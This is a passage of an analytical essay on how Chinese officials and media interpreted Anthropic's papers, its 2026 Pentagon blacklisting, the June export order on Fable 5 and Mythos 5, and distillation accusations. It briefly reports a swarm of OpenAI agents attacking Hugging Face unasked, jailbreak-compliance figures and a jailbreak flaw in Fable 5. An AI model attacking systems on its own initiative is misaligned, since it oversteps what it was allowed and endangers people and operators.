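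After DeepSeek released R1, Amodei returned to the subject in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need that many chips, which he thought American companies would certainly have. If Chinese companies got them too, he argued, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If they did not, the United States and its allies would hold a lead that might last, because advanced AI can help build better AI.

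He also distinguished DeepSeek from its government. He did not regard the company as an adversary, and its researchers struck him as smart, curious people who wanted to make useful technology, but he said they were "beholden to an authoritarian government". His argument, like Homeland Security's later case against DeepSeek, was about what the Chinese government could do with a strong Chinese model, whether or not the government had planned R1.

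OpenAI tied a longer list of requests to China in the proposals for a national AI Action Plan that it sent the Trump administration in March 2025. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one in every proposal. OpenAI gave competition with China as the reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright rules on training data. It also described DeepSeek as state-controlled, which nothing in the public record of DeepSeek's ownership at the time supported.

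Anthropic acted on its views in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, including their overseas subsidiaries (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms*, 2025). It explained that subsidiaries could obtain its technology for military use. That December, Tarun Chhabra (2025), a technology adviser in the Biden White House who had moved to Anthropic, told a Senate committee that no other frontier company had gone so far. He added that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". A Chinese official who saw Anthropic as an instrument of American policy could have quoted that statement as evidence.

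Anthropic gave its fullest statement in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper it published on 14 May 2026, in the week Trump met Xi in Beijing. It sketched two versions of the year 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, and the Party uses AI for repression at home and influence abroad. To reach the first, Anthropic asked Washington to do three things:

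- close the loopholes in chip controls, including smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad;
- restrict Chinese access to American models and punish distillation;
- promote exports of American AI.

Anthropic was less careful about attribution than Amodei had been sixteen months earlier. It placed Chinese laboratories under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party, and wrote of "the CCP's AI efforts" when it meant the work of several competing companies. It also warned against calling the competition a race, because a race has a finish line, but itself described a "race for compute".

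### Why Anthropic wants a lead, and Jeffrey Ding's objections

Amodei's case for an American lead rests partly on safety. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that if the two countries were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, because the economic and military value would be too great for either to stop without very strong evidence of danger. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic added that when a rival is close behind, companies release products sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate. It argued that a large lead gives both more time, and thought safety talks with China would also go best from that position.

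Anthropic supported this with evidence about Chinese safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In US government tests using a common method of bypassing a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese models had weaker safeguards, but they do not show that American companies would be more careful with a longer lead, which the argument depends on. American companies also compete with each other, and Amodei himself has warned that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom.

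Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, criticised the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He pointed out that the decisive date had moved from 2026–2027 in Amodei's essay to 2028. He also disputed how quickly AI would matter. Anthropic had written that a government could field a new military capability within weeks, but Ding's own research found that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread, and that electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He doubted that China would be better at adopting AI, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

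Much of the disagreement over export controls is about how soon AI will transform national power. If it does so within two or three years, a lead in chips now could be decisive, and the harm the controls do later matters less. If it takes a decade or more, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a stronger reason to do so. Ding's point about diffusion has held up better than his joke about the receding date. By the end of 2026, even Chinese specialists who opposed a slowdown agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI that helps build its successors. But no one can tell from faster progress in the laboratory how long an army or an economy will take to absorb the results.

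Ding was also unconvinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He welcomed Anthropic's wish to talk to Chinese experts, but thought tighter chip controls would undermine such talks, especially if governments one day want to use the chips to verify agreements. Chinese critics raised the same objection to Amodei's later proposals.

### A company protecting its market

Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published on 10 June, called Anthropic's paper ill-timed and closer to lobbying than research. The newspaper operates under China's science ministry, so its view carries some official approval without being a government statement. Its reporters argued that Anthropic wanted to belittle Chinese laboratories, turn political power against its competitors and profit from Washington's promotion of American AI abroad. They mainly cited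 prices, reporting that text from Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

The price gap gives Anthropic a reason to want Chinese competitors weakened. This does not settle whether the company is sincere, because it would ask for chip controls whether it truly feared the Party or only feared cheap competition. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies is better evidence, since it turned paying customers away. Even this is ambiguous, because the refusal also makes it harder for competitors to copy Claude.

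Scholars at a centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai developed the commercial reading further. Chinese universities are public institutions, but the centre's articles are analysis published under its own name or its scholars' names, and do not bind the government. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, examined an 11 June policy essay in which Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a certain threshold of computing power. Yao and Guo argued that Anthropic already pays for such testing, so a legal requirement would cost it little and would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers far more.

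Yao and Guo also saw an attempt by Amodei to win back the Trump administration, with which Anthropic was in dispute over military uses of its models. He had proposed banning fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, and they argued that a company concerned with the safety of all humanity would not have limited the ban in this way. If winning back the administration was his aim, he did not gain much, since the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic the next day to cut off foreign users from its newest models.

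The centre's other article, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), discusses Anthropic's proposal of 4 June that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together, under verification. Three days earlier, the company had filed confidentially for a public share sale, soon after a funding round valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the proposal, it released new models. The article argues that Anthropic's figures, such as its report that Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged, serve as both a warning to governments and an advertisement to investors.

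The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic had argued for regulation since at least 2023, and it was growing so fast that almost any policy statement in 2026 would have fallen close to some commercial milestone. In June, it was fair to complain that Anthropic offered only a vague willingness to slow down. That complaint became less fair after September, when the company promised outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to what an employee has.

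Much of this reading came from the United States. The Fudan article cited David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, who accused Anthropic of using fear to suppress cheaper open-source competitors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who spoke of "fear-based marketing". The American critic Dave Karpf later argued similarly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. Karpf agreed that unchecked competition was dangerous and objected mainly to letting the industry police itself.

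The commercial reading implies a low attribution weight because it explains Anthropic's statements by its own interests. The Fudan authors explicitly distinguished the company's position from the government's, noting that the White House had issued an executive order favouring voluntary partnerships two days before the pause proposal and had given the proposal no official support.

### An order that American companies help to define

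On 30 August 2026, less than four weeks before Xi was due in Washington, the social media account Yuyuantantian published an article whose title translates as "Anthropic has caught the American disease". The account has ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, and *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, describes it as a frequent channel for official thinking on policy. Officials can use such an account to test a position without committing themselves to it.

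Yuyuan Tantian (2026), in an English translation by the newsletter Sinocism, opens with Anthropic. It sets Amodei's vision of a world without disease or poverty beside his company's plan for a record share sale. It also cites a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent. It asks how a company that believed it was saving humanity came to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

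The rest of the article dealt with the coming talks. The writers wanted Washington to prove that its AI companies had to follow the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion with China. They said all the participants would have to agree on how to distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition. The Argentine news outlet Perfil carried a longer version of the Bloomberg report in Spanish, in which the writers described American proposals for controlling AI as an attempt to make China accept an order that American companies had partly defined.

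This reading gives the companies much more influence than the commercial reading does. The writers believed the companies had written part of the position American negotiators would bring to talks, so a diplomat could not ignore Anthropic's papers as mere lobbying. They did not portray Anthropic as Washington's mouthpiece either, since they accused the American government of repeatedly failing to guard safety limits against its own companies. The demand for audits follows from that accusation, because a government that cannot bind its companies cannot promise much on their behalf.

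The demand was also convenient for Beijing, because it put the burden of proof on Washington and gave Beijing a reason to delay. The two governments announced an AI dialogue at the September summit anyway, but its status was unclear by December. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the condition was ever Beijing's own.

Bloomberg's sources said Chinese officials were increasingly worried in private that someone would use Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, against China. The officials also asked why the company denied China access for ordinary purposes. These concerns may be a better guide to official thinking than the article, because the officials did not voice them for publication, although a leak can also be deliberate. The concerns were less about Amodei's opinions than about what his company's product could do and who could use it.

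### Three days in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

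Amodei proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic would do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He wanted the United States to keep its lead throughout. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also backed measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

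The Global Times, a nationalist state-run newspaper, replied on Sunday with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. In a longer passage, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newspaper said the aim was to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Of all the Chinese replies, this came closest to treating Amodei as speaking for the American government.

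The American government disagreed with Amodei. That same Sunday, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that the administration held that America could not slow down because China was not. Amodei's call for a slowdown counts as commercial on the four-step scale because he made it against his government's wishes. The commercial category covers conviction as well as profit.

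His passages on chips were closer to American policy, because Washington had restricted sales to China since 2022. A few days before the essay appeared, three US agencies, including the FBI, had also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models such as Claude. Because the company and the agencies made the same complaint within a week, a reader in Beijing had some reason to suspect coordination, though no public evidence shows any. Even on chips, Amodei did not simply repeat the administration's position, since Sacks had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

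An observer could reasonably have given fairly high weight to the part of the essay on chip restrictions, which existed in American law, and low weight to the part on the slowdown, which the president opposed. That judgment rests on what the government was doing, so it does not show the bias of Yarhi-Milo's hawks. The Global Times went further and treated the slowdown as a cover for containment. The newspaper had probably gone to press before Trump spoke.

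Other Chinese responses differed. On Monday 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was asked about the essay and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. His is the most authoritative public reply to Amodei, and in the remarks that the Associated Press quoted he did not attribute the essay to Washington. China Daily, another state newspaper, ran an opinion article that called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Within days, the state press had published two accounts of Amodei's motives, one that he was serving American hegemony and another that he was serving his shareholders.

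Alberto made a small mistake in the opposite direction when he reported in his newsletter that Xi had called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The phrase came from the Global Times editorial. The Chinese state has far more influence over that newspaper than Washington has over Anthropic, but its editorials are still not statements by Xi.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service, also published an essay on AI risk around this time. He called for China to move faster in building a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Schaefer thought he was also hinting that American laboratories were hypocritical. She concluded that China takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Chen's essay supports her conclusion, because a government that thought the danger was an American sales pitch would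 be unlikely to have its intelligence chief write about it. An American who took the rejection of Amodei's proposal as Beijing's view of AI safety would badly misjudge that view.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute identified the main obstacle from Beijing's side when she asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power that frontier AI needs. Amodei thinks the chip controls make a slowdown safe because they stop China from overtaking while American companies take more care, but a Chinese official would see them as making it one-sided, since China would be agreeing to go slower after the United States had deliberately weakened its position.

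Amodei's tone drew criticism. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that it was unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Alex Shultz (2026) mocked him for telling CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

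Chinese specialists discussed the slowdown again at a forum in Hong Kong, The Free Press Journal reported on 3 December, drawing on the South China Morning Post. By then Altman had also called for caution, and both men said their companies had slowed internal development. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He also called for mandatory reporting of incidents, as in civil aviation.

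These men advise the government or run institutes close to it, but they were speaking as experts on a panel. They objected to the proposal and the interests behind it, and the report does not show any of them treating Amodei as an agent of Washington. The moderator, Xue Lan, dean of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it, a point that would support outside checks.

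### Whether companies sold Washington a race

The article in Transformer, which draws on a forthcoming academic paper, argues that technology companies spread the idea of an AI race with China because it helped them win contracts, funding and lighter regulation, and that American policy then followed. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has argued since 2023 that large technology companies use competition with China to resist regulation. If this is right, the Yuyuantantian article had a point about who defines the American position.

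In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing made a similar argument in 2024. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, the chief executive of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War".

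These examples show that companies used the idea constantly, but they are weaker evidence that Washington got it from them. By the article's own account, American fears grew in 2017 after China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2019 the defence secretary asked technology companies for help against China. The article traces the chip controls of 2022 largely to officials who had worked at research institutes, several of them funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, as the author discloses.

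Companies also used the race with China to argue for opposing policies. Anthropic argued for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones, while investors such as Andreessen Horowitz argued against safety laws. The government can adopt at most one side's position on chips, so the race alone cannot explain its policy. The case for corporate influence is strongest on regulation, where most of the large companies wanted the same thing and the Trump administration largely gave it to them.

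Such frequent use makes each instance less informative to an observer in Beijing. In the earlier calculation, a company with purely commercial motives announced a race half the time. If it does so 95% of the time, an announcement with an attribution weight of 0.2 only slightly lowers the observer's belief that Washington favours restraint, from 0.57 to 0.55. The companies' papers can still help predict American policy, because a request from a company with access to the White House may become a rule a year later, even if nobody in government intends that when the request appears.

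The government also influences companies. Ding noticed that Anthropic's request for more exports of American AI repeated part of the administration's AI Action Plan, published ten months earlier. A company that wants officials in Washington to listen has reason to adopt the government's language, so similar wording does not show who persuaded whom.

The race story may also have distorted American views of China. The Transformer article points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Anthropic has a partial answer, because it counted the spread of AI through the economy and the security services as part of the competition, and the AI+ Initiative is about that spread. But a contest over adoption gives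 AI labs less reason to hurry than a race to build AGI would.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant remarked that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is not enough to show how far the plan changed Chinese policy. But because the plan was an official document, people at the conference did not have to guess whether it reflected the American government's position.

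## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the June 2026 export order

While Chinese writers were studying Anthropic's papers for clues to American policy, the US government was in open conflict with the company. It ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026 and labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain in March. In June it issued an order that took the company's two best models off the market for more than two weeks. These events make it unlikely that Anthropic speaks for the government. But they also support the opposite conclusion, because a government with this much power over a company may be able to use it whatever the company wants.

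### The contract terms and the blacklisting

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

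ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* recounts that on 23 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, summoned Anthropic and demanded that it remove Claude's safeguards to allow unrestricted military use. On the same day, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese laboratories of copying. On 27 February the administration ordered all federal agencies to phase out Claude within six months, and Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company of the radical left.

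On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defence or federal systems on security grounds. According to ChinaTalk, Washington had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. The State, Treasury and Health departments also told their staff to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI soon announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

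*“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. This gave observers contradictory evidence about the Pentagon's real opinion of Claude, since commanders were relying on a product that their department had declared a danger.

### Two laws and two courts

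Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Homeland Security used the second law against DeepSeek four months later.

| | Title 10 of the US Code, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | The judge struck it down on 27 August 2026 | Two of three judges upheld it on 25 September 2026 |
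| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks it | It remains in force, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment because it had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. The appeals court's majority concluded instead that the Pentagon made the designation because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

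The majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it accepted evidence that Anthropic had called a possible military operation a violation of its terms of use, and that researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude which it would not answer. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission, and the majority thought that fear reasonable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the Act as requiring malicious intent.

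According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version of Claude it supplied to the government, after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case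 Next?* (2026)).

That same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider list than the two uses Anthropic described. Anthropic had gone public the day before at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and its shares were falling. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, objected to the timing and said the administration needed to coordinate its messages better.

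### The June order

By early June the dispute was easing in parts of the government. Trump had just signed an order asking AI developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026).

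Two days after the release, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, warned the White House that users might be able to get around, or "jailbreak", those safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* relays Politico's account of what followed. Senior officials, including the treasury secretary, spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Dario Amodei answered that the flaw was narrow. The White House then gave the company 90 minutes to take its models down.

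Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order on the evening of 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic pointed out in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this included its own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, the company turned both models off for everyone, including American customers.

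Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June 2026 export order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export lawyers doubted its legality because customers use these models remotely and the rules do not cover remote access. Anthropic obeyed without waiting for a court ruling. The letter threatened criminal as well as civil penalties, and the company was preparing to sell shares.

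American officials offered several reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The former AI czar David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. According to a source in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

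The next day an unnamed official said that the administration did not expect to treat other companies the same way. The wording grew firmer as the story spread. Schwartz (2026), in *White House is unlikely to extend export restrictions to other AI companies*, reported for The Information that an extension was "unlikely". DigitalToday, a South Korean site, changed this to say that the administration had no plan to extend the controls, and GMT8 Press' *The US government has no intention of expanding export controls against Anthropic* (2026) stated that the White House would not extend them. A foreign ministry that relied on the GMT8 Press article would have mistaken the official's forecast for a commitment.

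*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested a way to test the motive for the order. If it was policy and not revenge for the Pentagon dispute, other laboratories would face the same limits. No other company received an export order in June, but the White House did ask OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed but objected to making such screening the norm. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, also told Congress that the limits on Anthropic were a step toward industry standards.

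The request to OpenAI makes pure revenge an unlikely explanation for the June order. A grudge is still possible, because Anthropic received a legal threat while OpenAI received a request. OpenAI may have been treated more gently because it had not yet released its model, or because it was on better terms with the White House, and the public evidence does not show which.

The Commerce Department let selected organisations in the United States use Mythos again in late June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look harder for security risks, work with the government on security for future models and report malicious use. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirements, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Trump's view had changed sooner. A week after the order, Axios asked him whether Anthropic was a threat to national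 security, and he answered, "Well, not now. But a week ago, maybe."

### What Chinese commentators concluded

In the first weeks of the Pentagon dispute, ChinaTalk and the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) each collected Chinese reactions from social media and from state-linked and commercial outlets. Neither measured how common each opinion was. Many writers enjoyed the irony that the American company most vocal about the Chinese threat was now considered a national security risk in Washington.

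The most common conclusion was that the United States could not govern AI coherently. One outlet described "chaos at the heart of US tech governance", and TMTPost, a business and technology site, predicted the end of the alliance between Washington and Silicon Valley. The Atlantic Council cautions that this picture suits Beijing, but later events supported much of it. Two courts reached opposite results on nearly identical facts, and in June the government restricted a model that it had reportedly just approved.

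Anyone who believed in this disorder should have been less inclined to see a single American plan behind a company's publications. Yet when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the Global Times still presented his essay as a plan to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The earlier commentary came from different writers, so this was not strictly a contradiction, but state media can portray the United States as disordered or as following a plan, depending on the story.

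Other commentators concluded that the state always prevails over company ethics. TMTPost predicted that power would crush idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics. Some cited Anthropic's decision in February to stop promising to pause training when its models reached set danger thresholds. That decision is weak evidence that Anthropic gave in to the state, because it concerned when Anthropic would build new models, which the Pentagon was not asking about. Anthropic had still not given way on the two disputed uses when Michael appeared on CNBC nine months later.

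Third, Chinese analysts asked why anyone should trust American AI if the Pentagon could demand it without limits. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that "so-called 'national security'" had become a tool for making companies serve the government's interests. American officials have long made a similar complaint about China, warning that its laws, including the National Intelligence Law, oblige companies to help the security services. Homeland Security made much the same case against DeepSeek in 2026.

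The comparison is partly fair, because Hegseth did demand unrestricted use and punished Anthropic for refusing. But the company could refuse in public, sue and win one of its two cases. A commenter on a Taiwanese forum asked whether Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, would dare to tell the Chinese army how it could use his models. Nobody has reported such a refusal by a Chinese laboratory, and most observers quoted in the ChinaTalk survey seem to think China settled the question long ago.

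Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the Chinese news site Guancha, offered the most careful reading. It attributed both Anthropic's hostility to Chinese laboratories and its refusal of the Pentagon to the belief that highly capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands. The column argued that Anthropic had joined in Washington's story about competition with China but had not taken its position from Washington. It wrote that the company "draws red lines in both directions". Another Guancha column took the opposite tone, calling the accusations of copying a case of a thief crying thief.

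The Xinzhi account has held up best. Someone who accepted it in March could have guessed that Amodei would keep asking for chip controls while opposing the president on the pace of AI, as he did in September. This would have surprised anyone who thought he was a government spokesman or that the government had forced him into submission.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told China Daily that punishing a company for its safeguards teaches the rest of the industry to put contracts first. In the same article, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University warned that the Pentagon's demands could start a global arms race in military AI (Yang, 2026, *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*).

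Commentary on the June order focused more on markets. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) described developers rethinking their reliance on American technology and a chance for Chinese competitors. When Washington withdrew the order, the state news agency Xinhua reported the facts without comment in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

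### Whether open conflict proves separation

Anthropic kept to its terms when that was expensive, went to court, and disagreed with the administration on other subjects, as we would expect if the company and the government really are separate. Its refusal can also serve as an index, because a staged quarrel would have needed the cooperation of federal judges and would have given a competitor the Pentagon's business.

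The refusal may have cost Anthropic less than it appeared to. Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart after the ban, and Anthropic's revenue reportedly jumped. Weijin Research, a Chinese analysis firm, had argued before the dispute that Anthropic's caution also protected it commercially. But the company could not have known in February that customers would reward it, and the government had threatened it with prosecution as well as lost contracts.

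A stronger objection is that Chinese authorities also discipline Chinese companies, and few Americans take this as proof that those companies are independent. CNAS treated Beijing's 2021 crackdown on speculative investment as evidence that the state had helped to steer High-Flyer towards AI. By that standard, Hegseth's blacklisting would show how closely Washington steers Anthropic. An observer has to apply the same test to both countries, and the sensible one is how the company behaved afterwards. High-Flyer moved towards the government's priorities, whereas Anthropic kept its terms and sued.

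The conflict also shows separation between Anthropic and the administration only on the subjects in dispute. They disagreed about autonomous weapons and surveillance, but a Chinese reader can learn little from that about chip controls, on which they broadly agreed.

### What the government could force the company to do

If instead the government's power makes firm and state act as one whenever something important is at stake, we would expect Anthropic to give in once officials care enough. The June order fits that prediction well. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake and lawyers doubted its legality, but the company had both models off that evening.

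The Pentagon dispute does not fit this claim well. Hegseth cared enough to use a measure meant for foreign adversaries, and he could exclude Anthropic from defence work, but by late November he still did not have the terms he wanted. In June the government had to stop a sale, which took a letter and a threat of prosecution. To get a model without restrictions, it needed either the company's agreement or a law to compel the company. The two cases therefore support a narrower claim, that Washington can quickly block an American laboratory's product but has not shown that it can make the laboratory build or license something against its will.

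Neither case shows what would happen in a war with China, when the government might find a legal way to compel Anthropic or the company might change its mind. A Chinese military planner would be prudent to assume that the United States could use Claude in such a war, since it reportedly did so against Iran. But that assumption is about capability, and it gives no reason to read Amodei's essays as statements of what the American government intends.

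The June order should change how foreign governments interpret product releases more than how they interpret essays. Before 12 June, an observer could treat the release of a new American model as the company's own decision. The government then showed that it could withdraw a model within hours, and Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. On the four-step scale, the return of Fable 5 was at least state-tolerated, and observers should give more attribution weight to later releases by leading American laboratories. Foreign governments now have better grounds for complaining to Washington about what such a model can do.

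The order also showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that they might decide not to build on American AI, which would undermine the administration's campaign to sell it abroad. Nothing suggests that officials intended this. A rival who assumed they intended every effect of the order would have concluded that Washington wanted to drive its allies towards Chinese models.

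For Chinese officials worried about Mythos, the June order was mixed evidence of US intentions. Washington took the danger seriously enough to shut the model off, but when it first relaxed the order, it restored access only to organisations it had chosen.

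## Accusations that Chinese labs copied American models

On 23 February 2026, the day Hegseth summoned Anthropic to the Pentagon, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude. OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of something similar for more than a year. Both companies were complaining about competitors, but by September three American security agencies had made the same accusation, and China's commerce ministry had rejected it on behalf of the whole Chinese AI industry.

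### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer gives a strong model many questions or tasks and trains another model to imitate its answers, without using the first model's parameters or code. This is much cheaper than developing the same skills independently.

AI companies routinely distill their own models, turning a large one into smaller versions that cost less to run. Anthropic described distillation as widely used and legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post in which it accused the Chinese laboratories.

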